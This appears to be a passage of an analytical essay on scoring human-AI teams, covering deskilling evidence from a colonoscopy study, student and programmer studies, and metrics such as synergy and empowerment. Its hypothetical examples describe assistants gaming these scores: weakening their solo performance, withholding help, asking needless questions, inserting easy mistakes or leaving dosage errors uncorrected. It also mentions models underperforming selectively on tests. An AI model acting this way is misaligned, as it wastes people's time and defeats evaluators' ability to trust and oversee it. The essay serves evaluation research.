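She can still be wrong by her own standard. The AI may have attached a story to the wrong brother, which she would mind if she noticed. It may also have changed her idea of what she wanted, as half the analysts in the coin-flip trial came to see the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Her thumbs-up wouldn't reveal either problem.

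When a woman writes a man's eulogy with an AI and also grades the result, a relative can check the stories while she alone judges the emphasis and tone. Before the AI suggests anything, she can also write a few lines about what the eulogy has to convey, then compare the finished text with them. This takes minutes, but it can't show whether the AI steered her or she honestly changed her mind. She may discover while writing that the fishing trips mattered more than his career, and a good collaborator might have helped her see it. If the text departs from her notes, the evaluator should ask her why before taking off points.

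Asking her which of two versions she prefers may also work better than asking for a mark out of ten, because a more generous mood raises both versions alike. Zhang and colleagues found no clear change in how much weight researchers gave to originality, clarity and other qualities, which gives some reason to think that people's priorities are steadier than their marks. She could compare an early draft with the final text a few weeks later, without labels, though she would probably recognize them. The funeral would be over by then, so her answer could only help the developer improve the assistant for someone else.

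## Loss of unaided skill that session scores do not show

Even a perfectly graded team score covers only the session in which the team did the work. A doctor who diagnoses 100 cases with an AI this month carries whatever she learned or forgot into the next, and she may one day have to work alone. Her *unaided skill* is how well she does the task without the AI. Averages of team performance don't measure how this skill changes. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that their pooled estimates don't establish how working with AI affects learning or the retention of skills.

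### A model of practice and forgetting

Suppose the doctor would get a share s of her cases right on her own. On a share m of them she leaves the thinking to the AI. On the others she works out her own diagnosis before looking at the AI's, which keeps her in practice. Her skill next month is then

s + a(1 − m)(0.70 − s) − b·m·(s − 0.50).

The middle term represents learning, with practice moving her skill toward 0.70 at a speed set by a. The last term represents forgetting. Without practice, her skill falls toward 0.50 at a speed set by b.

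Before the hospital bought the AI, she worked out every case herself and her skill was 0.70. The AI is right 90 percent of the time and she always adopts its answer in the end, so the team scores 0.90 however much she practices. But practice takes time, and she soon works out only one case in four herself (m = 0.75). If a and b are both 0.1, her skill moves a tenth of the remaining distance toward 0.55 each month. It falls to 0.63 after six months, 0.59 after a year and about 0.55 after three years.

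| Measure | At the start | Three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Team score | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Unaided skill (human-alone score) | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Augmentation | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Synergy | 0 | 0 |
| Expected score if the AI is unavailable a tenth of the time | 0.880 | 0.865 |

The team score doesn't change, but augmentation rises because evaluators now subtract a lower human-alone score from it. Suppose another assistant made the doctor attempt every case before it displayed an answer. Her skill would stay at 0.70 and the team would still score 0.90, but this assistant would score 15 points lower on an augmentation leaderboard. It would also do worse on any score that penalizes the use of her time.

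Evaluators could instead subtract the score of doctors who have never used the AI. Augmentation would then stay at 0.20, so the measure would no longer reward the loss of unaided skill, but it still wouldn't show it. People who have never used AI are also becoming scarce, at least among programmers, as METR found.

The last row of the table is calculated as 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × s. It drops by only 1.5 points, but the whole loss comes from the days without the AI, when 15 more patients in every 100 get a wrong diagnosis.

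How far her skill falls depends on how quickly she forgets. If she forgot only a third as fast as she learned, her skill would settle at 0.60. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) models AI help as replacing human effort one for one. In that model, more help always lowers people's long-run skill, but their productivity falls only if skill decays fast enough.

A person may also delegate a growing share of cases over time. In the model of *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026), people delegate more when the AI outperforms them, so a drop in skill can lead to more delegation and a further drop. Their eventual skill and reliance depend partly on how skilled and reliant they were at the start.

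Checking is also less worthwhile for a less skilled reviewer. In the earlier checking example, the reviewer stopped once the AI was more than 85 percent accurate. If she could fix 30 percent of the errors she caught instead of 40, she would stop at 80 percent. Once she stops checking, she gets even less practice.

### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

The closest real counterpart to this example comes from four Polish clinics that introduced an AI for spotting polyps at the end of 2021. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares how well doctors performed colonoscopies without the AI in roughly the three months before and after its introduction. The clinics switched the AI on and off by date, so the doctors kept doing some examinations without it. Each of the 19 doctors had already done more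 than 2,000 colonoscopies.

In the study, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of examinations before the clinics had the AI. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of examinations without the AI and 25.3 percent with it.

An evaluator who looked only at the second period would conclude that the AI raised the detection rate by 2.9 points, even though the doctors found adenomas less often with the AI than they had before it was introduced. Chance could explain either difference, but it is a less likely explanation for the drop in unaided detection from 28.4 to 22.4 percent (95 percent confidence interval for the drop, 1.6 to 10.5 points).

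Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the same thing has inflated the results of randomized trials, which have found that AI raises detection by about 8 points on average. If the doctors in those trials had become used to AI, they may have done worse than normal without it, which would make the AI look better than it is. Augmentation in the worked example has the same flaw, but nobody has yet shown that the flaw affected those trials.

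The drop may have other causes, because nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed, and the researchers had no record of how long they spent looking. The later patients were also slightly younger and more often male. The drop remained after adjustment for age and sex, but adjustment can't remove differences that nobody recorded. The drop was largest at the two clinics with the highest initial rates, and part of it may have been a return to normal after a few good months. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after).

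Three months also seems a short time for doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience to lose a skill. They may have looked less carefully because they had come to expect the AI to point things out. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less focused and less motivated. A missed adenoma is equally bad for the patient either way, but the remedy may differ. Doctors might start looking carefully again soon after seeing their results, while a lost skill would take practice to rebuild.

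### Practice problems that students didn't learn from

Most of the other evidence concerns people who are still learning a skill. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, distinguishes them from people who use a skill they already have, and argues that records of AI use reveal much more about the second group. These records contain millions of tasks and outputs, but they don't show whether anyone could later do the tasks without AI.

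*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), later published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. The experiment covered about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practiced without AI, another used GPT-4 through an interface like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third used a tutor version that gave hints prepared by teachers and withheld the solutions. All the students then took an exam without AI.

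| Version of GPT-4 | Practice grades compared with no AI | Exam grades compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | +48% | −17% |
| Tutor with hints | +127% | About the same |

Bastani and colleagues found that students with the ordinary chatbot tried to use it as a "crutch" during practice. The tutor, which gave hints, largely avoided the harm to unaided skill. Fan cautions, though, that finding no detectable difference on the exam doesn't prove that the hints removed the harm.

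A developer who compared the two versions by practice grades would have correctly chosen the tutor, which was also better for learning. But by the same grades, both versions would have looked far better than no AI, even though one left students worse off and the other's 127 percent gain had disappeared by the exam. Asking the students would not have helped much, since those who used AI were too optimistic about their own learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

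Fan describes a larger but weaker study by Rismanchian and colleagues, which found a similar split in 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on the kinds of problems it could solve. Their results improved on unsupervised work and got worse on supervised tests. The study compares time periods rather than randomly assigned groups, so other changes may have contributed.

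### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether something similar happens to people who already know their trade. They had 52 programmers complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on reading code, finding errors and understanding the library's main ideas.

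Participants with the AI assistant averaged 50 percent on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67 percent, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). It was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill a person most needs to supervise an AI that writes code. Participants without the assistant ran into more errors during the tasks (a median of three, compared with one) and had to resolve them on their own, which Shen and Tamkin think is why they learned more.

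The assistant didn't make people significantly faster on average, but everyone who had it finished both tasks, while 4 of the 26 people without it ran out of time. A score based on finished work would have favored the AI group.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted most of the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the AI | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
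| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

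The people in the first and last rows handed in much the same kind of AI-written code. Their team scores could differ only because of the time they took, and the group that learned less would score higher. But the groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the AI. The two who scored 86 percent may have been unusually curious or capable, so we can't conclude from the table that anyone who copied their approach would learn as much.

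The setting probably encouraged shortcuts too. Participants received a flat fee, were told to work as fast as possible and had no further use for the library. Some said afterwards that they had been "lazy" and wished they had paid more attention. The quiz followed immediately, so the experiment measured what people learned in under an hour rather than over months in a job. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents, which need less human input than a chat assistant, to reduce learning further, but they didn't test one.

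Their pilot studies also show how hard it is to measure unaided skill. In the first pilot, 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter still did despite stricter warnings. The researchers then switched to a recruitment platform that let them record participants' screens.

### Students who learned more with AI

Other experiments have found that people learn more with AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They let a randomly chosen group use any AI tool and gave those students an ordinary ChatGPT account. On an immediate test without AI, this group scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the rest, who averaged 56.3 percent. It was still 5.1 points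 ahead on another unaided test a week later.

Cheating was more common in the AI group and could account for up to a third of the first gain, by Contractor and Reyes's estimate. The time limit matters more for judging everyday use. Students with AI studied for as long as the others, but spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. Outside a laboratory, many would presumably use AI to finish sooner, so Contractor and Reyes don't conclude that widespread use will raise learning overall.

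They also read the students' chats and separated those who mainly had the AI do the work from those who mainly worked with it, for instance by asking for explanations. The table shows the difference, in standard deviations, between each group and students who had no AI.

| Outcome | AI did the work | Student worked with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Essay quality in the session with AI | +0.54 | +0.05 |
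| Essay quality a week later without AI | +0.02 | +0.22 |
| Test right after the session, without AI | +0.33 | +0.44 |
| Test a week later, without AI | +0.19 | +0.29 |

The quality of the essays written with AI is the closest measure here to a team score, and by that measure letting the AI do the work looked about ten times as useful. A week later, only the students who had worked with the AI still appeared to write better essays. Each group had fewer than 40 students, the students again chose their own approach, and most of the later differences are too uncertain to rely on individually. But the pattern should still worry developers, because an assistant tuned to produce better essays during the session would push students toward the approach with the smaller lasting benefit.

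Contractor and Reyes compared their result with 22 others from 13 randomized experiments and put the average effect on learning at a gain of 0.18 standard deviations. The effect was often negative where the AI could do the practice for the learner and positive where it acted as a coach. *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning* (190researchblog) describes one of the gains, from an experiment in which 334 university students prepared for an economics exam with or without an AI tutor. Fan reports a larger gain, of 0.98 standard deviations, among people who practiced responding with empathy while an AI evaluated and guided them.

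Fan also reports clear losses. In trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 people, AI help improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among those who asked for solutions rather than hints. Barcaui gave 120 people a surprise test 45 days after they had studied. Those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally.

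Using AI did not always make people less skilled in these studies, and how they used it seems to matter most. But no experiment that Fan reviewed randomly assigned how much of the thinking people did themselves. Some assigned different kinds of assistant, and others recorded how people chose to use the one they had. Fan concludes that the evidence can't yet support a claim about whole populations in either direction.

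### The irony of automation

The experiments with students and programmers tested whether people acquire a skill. Researchers have worried about people losing skills they already have since at least 1983, when the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. An automated system takes over the routine work that kept its operators in practice, but they remain responsible for stepping in when it fails. The better the system, the less practice they get and the less ready they are to intervene.

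Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents and sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer." A person who supervises an agent has to follow a long series of actions, judge each request for approval and remember what the agent is trying to do. This takes sustained attention and knowledge of the task. But supervisors gather less evidence and solve fewer problems than they would if they did the work themselves, so they gradually lose the knowledge they need to judge it, and newcomers may never acquire that knowledge.

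Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop that would make this a Goodhart failure. If tired or deskilled supervisors approve plans because they are fluent and easy to skim, training on those approvals will produce more such plans, and the supervisors will use their judgment even less. No study has observed the whole loop. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, training on approval made wrong answers harder for people to detect, which supports one part of it.

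One objection is that people will adapt to AI, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorize while it works, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust to them. Contractor and Reyes's experiment offers some support for the objection. Students who hadn't used AI in it guessed that AI would have raised their scores by 25 points, while those who had used it guessed 4 points, close to the true effect of 5. Experience can evidently correct people's beliefs about AI, but a doctor who has forgotten how to diagnose some cases won't regain that skill just by knowing how much she relies on AI.

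As a remedy, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the task without AI, or alternate between doing it with and without AI. This lowers m in the model. A hospital would have to pay for the time, and the team score would show no benefit unless evaluators also tested people without the AI.

### Skills worth losing

People stop practicing many skills once a tool does the job reliably, usually without harm. Few accountants still add long columns of figures by hand, for example. Shen and Tamkin accept this for part of programming. They left code-writing questions out of their quiz because anyone can fix syntax errors with a quick search or a question to an AI, and they expect remembering such details to matter less in the future.

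The worked example also partly supports letting the skill decline. Even with the doctor's skill down to 0.55 and the AI unavailable a tenth of the time, the hospital gets 86.5 percent of diagnoses right, compared with 70 percent if it had never bought the AI. The hospital would be worse off only if the AI were unavailable more than 57 percent of the time. Practice also brings little benefit for the effort. If the doctor worked out ten more cases in every hundred herself, her unaided skill would eventually rise by 0.02. With the AI unavailable a tenth of the time, that would add only 0.2 correct diagnoses per 100 patients.

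This calculation assumes that her skill is useful only when the AI is unavailable. If she also has to check the AI, she needs the skill every day. The physicians in the heart-sound trial could still reject the AI's wrong answers because they could judge the sounds for themselves. Someone who had lost that ability would have had nothing to compare the AI's answers with and might not have noticed the errors.

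When a person's role is to take over from the AI, the harm from lost skill depends on how long the work can wait and whether anyone else can do it. A programmer whose assistant goes offline can often do something else until it returns, but a doctor whose AI fails during a colonoscopy has to carry on without it. An outage can also affect every doctor in a hospital at once, so nearby colleagues may not be able to help if they have all relied on the same system.

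The loss lasts longest when the person also trains others. A doctor whose skill has fallen to 0.55 has less to teach, and her trainees may never reach the 0.70 she started from. Fan points to economic models in which automating entry-level work removes the tasks junior staff learn from. A few well-practiced specialists could be enough to check the AI's work and teach newcomers. But each hospital can save money by relying on other hospitals to keep such specialists in practice, and if they all do so, newcomers may have nobody to learn from.

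## Scores that measure the difference the human makes

A plain team score rewards good results, whoever produced them. Evaluators who also want the person to contribute can try to score the difference the person makes, for example by subtracting solo scores from the team score or by measuring how much the person's actions affect what happens later. For each such score, it helps to ask how a team would score if the person approved everything without reading it, and what a developer would build to raise the score.

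### Subtracting the solo scores

Suppose a doctor gets 70 percent of cases right alone and the AI gets 90 percent. If she approves every AI diagnosis without reading it, the team scores 0.90, an augmentation of 0.20. If she caught every wrong diagnosis and corrected 40 percent of them, the team would score 0.94, an augmentation of 0.24. A developer can therefore get five-sixths of the augmentation that an excellent reviewer would produce, even if the doctor reviews nothing. Augmentation also rises if the doctor's skill declines.

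Scoring synergy removes this reward, since approving the AI's work without reading it scores zero however accurate the AI becomes. The excellent reviewer scores 0.04. Kulveit and colleagues make synergy the focus of team evaluation, asking whether a team can do what neither partner could do alone, or do it much better. Measuring synergy requires a score for the AI working alone, and fewer than a tenth of the results in the latest analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues had one.

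But synergy also rises when the AI gets worse at working alone. For example, an assistant that used to check each diagnosis against the lab results before answering might be replaced by a version that first asks the doctor whether to check. The doctor always clicks "yes", so the team still scores 0.90. In the AI-alone test, nobody is there to click, so the assistant submits unchecked diagnoses and scores 0.80. Synergy is now 0.10, although the doctor contributes nothing new and no patient is better off. Lowering the solo score further would keep raising synergy until the solo score reached the doctor's 0.70, where synergy would equal augmentation.

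A lab can inflate the gap between team and solo scores without intending to. Suppose it tests 20 versions of an assistant that are all equally good, with true team and solo scores of 0.90, and measures each score on a separate set of 100 cases. Luck typically moves each measured score by about 0.03. If the lab keeps the version whose team score most exceeds its solo score, that version will show a synergy of about 0.08 on average, half of it because its solo score came out too low. A retest would expose the error, because the luck wouldn't repeat.

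Real differences between versions remain on a retest. Suppose the versions' true solo and team scores vary independently, with standard deviations of 3 points for solo scores and 1 point for team scores. Solo scores could well vary more, because a person compensates for some of an AI's quirks. On average, nine-tenths of the winner's lead in synergy would then come from its low solo score (3² / (3² + 1²)). If the lab builds the next 20 versions from the winner and selects again, the solo score will keep drifting down.

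In an experiment by Amin and colleagues with photographs of dogs and everyday objects, training the AI for team accuracy instead of its own accuracy raised synergy from −0.8 to 5.8 points. Only 1.8 of those 6.6 points came from the team's improvement. The other 4.8 came from a drop in the AI's solo score, though this wasn't gaming. Bansal and colleagues found that honest training for the team can lower the solo score, so a drop isn't proof of gaming. Language models can also underperform selectively on tests, so a low solo score may not reflect what a model can do.

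The swap test would detect the needless click, since a program that always clicks "yes" would also score 0.90. But the test would miss an assistant that made blatant mistakes in 10 easy cases out of 100 for the doctor to fix. The program would leave those mistakes in and score 0.80, so the test would count her corrections as a real difference, even though the team needs them only because the AI got worse.

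Evaluators could instead subtract the same number from every team's score, such as the best solo score any AI has achieved on the task. A developer would then gain nothing by weakening its own AI. But the teams would rank just as they do on the plain team score, so a team with the strongest AI could again win by approving everything. To remove the reward for approving work unread, the baseline has to depend on each team's own AI, but developers can then raise their team scores by making their AI do worse alone. A partial remedy is to have outside specialists measure each system's solo score and try to get the best performance out of it. They would presumably notice an assistant that held back its work until a human clicked.

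### What an extra minute adds

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab defines the marginal value of human time, ∂f/∂L, as the gain in team score from one more minute of the person's time. It is zero for a doctor who approves everything without reading it, but also close to zero for one who has already told the AI everything useful.

The table compares two invented assistants. One asks the doctor a good question right away. The other has most of the answer from the start but gives it to her in pieces as she asks for more.

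| Doctor's time per case | Team score, asks right away | Team score, withholds help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 1 minute | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 3 minutes | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 5 minutes | 0.94 | 0.94 |

At three minutes, another minute adds nothing with the helpful assistant but adds 2 points with the one that withholds help. A leaderboard based on marginal value at that point would rank the withholding assistant higher, even though it wastes four minutes of her time per case.

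An assistant could get the same effect by asking needless questions and waiting for her to answer. It would then need her to reply, even though the content of her reply made no difference. An evaluator can test for this by giving the assistant different answers to the same question. If the diagnosis never changes, the question probably served only to use up her time.

Publishing the whole curve, as in the table, shows when an assistant is withholding help, because the helpful assistant never scores lower than the one that withholds it. But the curve is hard to measure. Doctors spend longer on difficult cases, so ordinary records would make extra time look useless or even harmful. Kulveit and colleagues note that Haupt and Brynjolfsson propose randomized trials to find the causal effect of changing the inputs. Here, that means assigning the doctor's time limits at random. Detecting a 2-point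 difference between two time limits would take about 3,200 cases for each, by the earlier calculation for telling 90 from 92 percent.

### Choosing between the human's answer and the AI's

Synergy shows whether a team beat its better partner, but not how much better the team could have done. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) provide a benchmark for this in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is accepting the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. By that definition, accepting wrong advice is overreliance. But in several experiments where people lost most of their points by accepting wrong advice, the team also scored below the AI alone, which suggests that people relied on the AI too little.

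In their framework the person first answers alone and then sees the AI's answer. An ideal decision-maker sees the case and both answers, knows how often each partner is right in cases like this one, and picks the answer more likely to be correct. Guo and colleagues define four quantities:

- The *baseline* is the better of the two solo scores.
- The *benchmark* is the ideal decision-maker's score.
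- *Reliance loss* is what the ideal decision-maker would lose by having to side with the AI exactly as often as the real person does when the two answers differ.
- *Discrimination loss* is what the real person loses beyond that, by siding with the AI in the wrong cases.

They divide both losses by the gap between benchmark and baseline, which is the most that combining the two partners' answers could add.

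Suppose the hospital's doctor and AI agree on 60 of 100 cases and are right on all of them. They disagree on the other 40. In 30 of these, the AI is right 27 times and the doctor 3 times. In the remaining 10, the patient has told the doctor something that isn't in the file, and she is right 7 times and the AI 3 times. The solo scores are again 70 for the doctor and 90 for the AI. The ideal decision-maker sides with the AI in the 30 cases and with the doctor in the 10, and gets 60 + 27 + 7 = 94 right. Perfect hindsight would give 100, which isn't a fair standard because nobody could know in advance which 3 of the 10 the AI would get right.

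| When the doctor overrules the AI | Expected score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 90 | 4 | 0 |
| In 5 of the 10 cases with extra information | 92 | 2 | 0 |
| In 5 of those 10 and 5 of the other 30 | 88 | 0 | 6 |
| In all 10 cases with extra information | 94 | 0 | 0 |

The losses in the table are in points, before dividing by the gap of 4. The doctor who scores 88 overrules the AI exactly as often as she should, but in the wrong cases. Telling her to trust the AI more or less wouldn't fix that. The doctor who approves everything has no discrimination loss, because she never chooses which cases to overrule. A developer rewarded only for reducing discrimination loss could get a perfect mark by persuading doctors to stop overruling the AI, so the two losses have to count together.

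Guo and colleagues reanalyzed three published experiments. In one, led by Bansal, people answered law school admission questions with an AI of about their own ability. The teams beat both partners' solo scores but gained only a small part of what was possible. The original paper suggested that explanations hadn't helped because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did rely on it slightly too much, but nearly all the loss came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions. In the second experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained little from their answers, so the experiment could hardly have found synergy with any interface. In the third, on predicting whether defendants would be arrested again, people did better when they gave a probability than when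 they had to answer yes or no.

The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is unique, as hotel reviews are, because nobody can count how often each partner is right in cases like it. Guo and colleagues so calculate a range. The upper end treats the outcomes in the data as if the ideal decision-maker could have known them, and the lower end groups similar cases together. Their main results use the upper end, but they report that the conclusions also hold at the lower end. The ideal decision-maker also has to pick one of the two answers, so the framework doesn't account for a third diagnosis that the doctor and the AI reach only by talking.

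Scoring a team by the share of the possible gain it achieves would give zero to a doctor who approves everything without reading it. But this score still depends on the AI's solo score. Suppose the AI made blatant mistakes in 10 of the 60 cases that both partners used to get right. Its solo score would fall to 80, and the possible gain would grow from 4 points to 14. A doctor who fixed those 10 mistakes and approved everything else would bring the team back to 90. The team would have achieved 10 of the 14 points, or 71 percent, with the same number of correct diagnoses that scored zero before.

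### What the person knows and the AI doesn't

A team can fail to use something valuable that the person knows. To measure what each partner could add, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, define the added value of a piece of information V, for someone who already has the decisions D, as

R(D and V) − R(D),

where R is the score of an ideal decision-maker who has the information in parentheses. To find what the doctor can add, let D be the AI's answers and V hers.

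With the AI's answers alone, the ideal decision-maker in the hospital gets 90 cases right. Adding only the doctor's answers doesn't help, because the AI is right in 30 of the 40 disagreements, so the best policy is still to follow it every time. Adding her answers and a note of whether the patient told her something new raises the score to 94. Her input therefore adds 4 points, but only if the interface asks what she is basing her diagnosis on as well as the diagnosis itself. If an evaluator used her approvals of the AI's output as her answers, they would repeat the AI's answers and add nothing, so approving output without reading it earns no credit on this measure.

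Guo and colleagues applied this measure to chest X-rays, using blood tests to judge correctness. For all five AI models they tested, the model's predictions and radiologists' written reports each added information the other lacked. In data on detecting faked videos, the AI's predictions contained about 65 percent of the available useful information, and people's own judgments contained about 15 percent. When people could see the AI's predictions, their final judgments contained only about 30 percent, so they lost more than half of the information the AI gave them.

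Guo and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 421 people estimated house prices, first alone and then with an AI. Two AIs were about equally accurate, but one used two facts that the researchers had disguised as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so people could make little sense of them. By the ideal decision-maker's standard, that AI could improve people's estimates by 2.6 percentage points more than the other AI could. In practice, it reduced their errors by only 0.3 points more (6.2 versus 6.0). The advantage grew to 1.6 points when the display highlighted where the AI had information that people lacked. The measure ranked the two AIs correctly, but it describes potential, and people used little of that potential without the highlighting. The researchers also built the difference between the AIs into the experiment, which they call a proof of concept.

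*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that better scores on ordinary benchmarks are evidence that an AI's answers have become more valuable on their own, but that an AI that assists people should be judged by the joint value of its information and theirs.

A developer who optimized the human's added value could raise it by making the AI ignore information. If the AI stopped reading lab results, the doctor would have more to contribute, just as the disguised features gave the AI more to contribute in the house-price experiment. Tracking the joint value as well would reveal some of these cases, because it falls when neither partner uses the lab results, but it wouldn't fall if the doctor supplied them all by hand.

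### Rewarding influence over what happens next

The measures so far need a correct answer. *Empowerment* objectives don't, which makes them attractive for work such as the eulogy, where the person's aims are the standard. They reward an assistant for increasing a person's ability to affect what happens later. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed this as an alternative to guessing what the person wants, since guesses can be wrong. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, developed a version that works in more complex settings. They add up, over time,

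γᵗ · I(aₜ ; s⁺ | sₜ),

where sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ is the person's action, s⁺ is some later situation, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. I is the *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing the action helps to predict the later situation. If a doctor is equally likely to choose any of four treatment plans and each leads to a different outcome, her choice carries 2 bits of information. If the outcome is the same whatever she chooses, it carries none.

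Myers and colleagues calculate a person's influence from what the person actually does and call the result *effective empowerment*. A doctor who always clicks "approve" has none, because her action never varies. The older definition of empowerment uses the greatest influence she could have, so a working veto would count even if she never used it.

Myers and colleagues prove that, over a long enough horizon, higher effective empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for the person's average success. The proof assumes that the person can eventually reach any situation and has goals spread evenly over all situations. Myers and colleagues also tested their assistant with simulated human players in the cooking game Overcooked. It earned 72, 8 and 91 points in three kitchens, compared with 59, 6 and 69 for a partner that moved at random. Du and colleagues' method did no better than the random partner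 in any of the kitchens.

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to assistants that complete computer code as a programmer types. They reasoned that predictable code carries little of the programmer's influence, so the assistant should write it and the programmer should take over where the code becomes unpredictable. They used a language model to find that point in existing programs by estimating the probability of each continuation. The assistant learned to write the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold, then stop. This method requires no ratings from people, so training does not reward the assistant for winning their approval.

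In tests where another language model played the programmer, one of the assistants had more than twice the success rate of the strongest alternative. Ellis and colleagues then had 18 people use that assistant and an untrained one for 15 minutes each, without knowing which was which.

| Measure | Empowerment assistant | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| People who would rather use it | 14 | 4 |
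| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 44 | 82 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

This is encouraging evidence that people like an assistant that leaves decisions to them. But the study was small, it compared preferences and acceptance rather than how many problems people solved, and the alternative was a fairly weak model. Competitive programming problems also have little in common with most work.

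Ellis and colleagues' own measure of good assistance shows how easily a score can pull the other way. For each correct program, their *discounted pass rate* is

0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written),

counting what the human reads and writes. They designed it so that an assistant gets no credit for persuading people to accept flawed code, or for standing by while they solve the problem themselves. But a person who writes 400 tokens of a correct program earns 0.82, and a person who accepts 400 tokens from the assistant earns 0.96. They didn't train on this score. A developer who did would have a reason to leave the programmer as little to write as possible.

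A more basic weakness of empowerment is that mutual information doesn't depend on whether the person cares about the outcome. If an assistant lets the doctor choose among eight page layouts for her report, that choice can carry 3 bits, while the decision whether to operate carries at most 1. Predictability is an equally rough guide to importance. A variable's name may be hard to predict but unimportant, and a daughter may want to write even the most predictable sentence in her father's eulogy herself.

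Maximizing influence can also work against what a person wants. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family whose vacation options shrink when they have a child, but an assistant shouldn't discourage them from having one for that reason. In one of their Overcooked kitchens, the assistant helped the human fill an empty pot even though another was nearly full, because this gave the human's actions more effect. A medical assistant trained this way might not correct a doctor's dosage error, because the correction would make the outcome depend less on the doctor.

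Giving one person more influence can leave others with less. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a simulated user, a bystander and an assistant in small grid worlds with randomly placed walls and boxes. Assistants trained to empower the user left the bystander with less influence than a randomly acting assistant did in 27 to 56 percent of the layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. One learned to sit on the square the bystander was trying to reach. Assistants that inferred the user's goal reduced the bystander's influence more often, in 49 to 96 percent of layouts. When the assistant was rewarded for the influence of both people, the bystander gained influence in about half of the layouts where they had lost it, but the user reached fewer goals. A hospital would face the same choice between the doctor's influence and that of nurses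 and patients.

### The scores compared

| Score | What it rewards | Failure it blocks | Failure it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | Doing better than the unaided human | AI that makes people's results worse | Unread approval of a strong AI, and loss of unaided skill |
| Synergy | Doing better than both partners alone | Credit for unread approval | An AI that does worse alone |
| Marginal value of human time | Results that improve as the person spends longer | Reviewers whose time changes nothing | Withheld help and needless questions |
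| Share of the possible gain | Choosing well between the human's answer and the AI's | Blanket approval and misplaced overruling | Blatant AI mistakes that are easy to fix |
| Added value of human information | Human answers that hold something the AI's lack | Approvals that pass for independent judgment | An AI that ignores what people could supply |
| Effective empowerment | Outcomes that depend on what the person does | People whose actions have no effect | Trivial choices, uncorrected mistakes and less influence for others |

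## Tasks and tests that give the human something to catch or supply

Evaluators can also keep an ordinary team score and change the tasks. If the AI reliably fails a task by itself, a person who approves everything it produces fails too, so a good score has to come partly from the person. Evaluators can get a similar effect by inserting a mistake into the AI's output, or by giving the person a fact that the AI needs.

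### Coding problems that the AI fails alone

*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) presents a programming benchmark made of problems that AI systems almost never solve alone. Each of its 45 templates produces many versions of a task with different numbers, names and settings. The researchers started from standard programming exercises and made them harder for an AI to interpret, for example by leaving requirements vague or including misleading old code. They also added tedious work that a person would want to hand to the AI.

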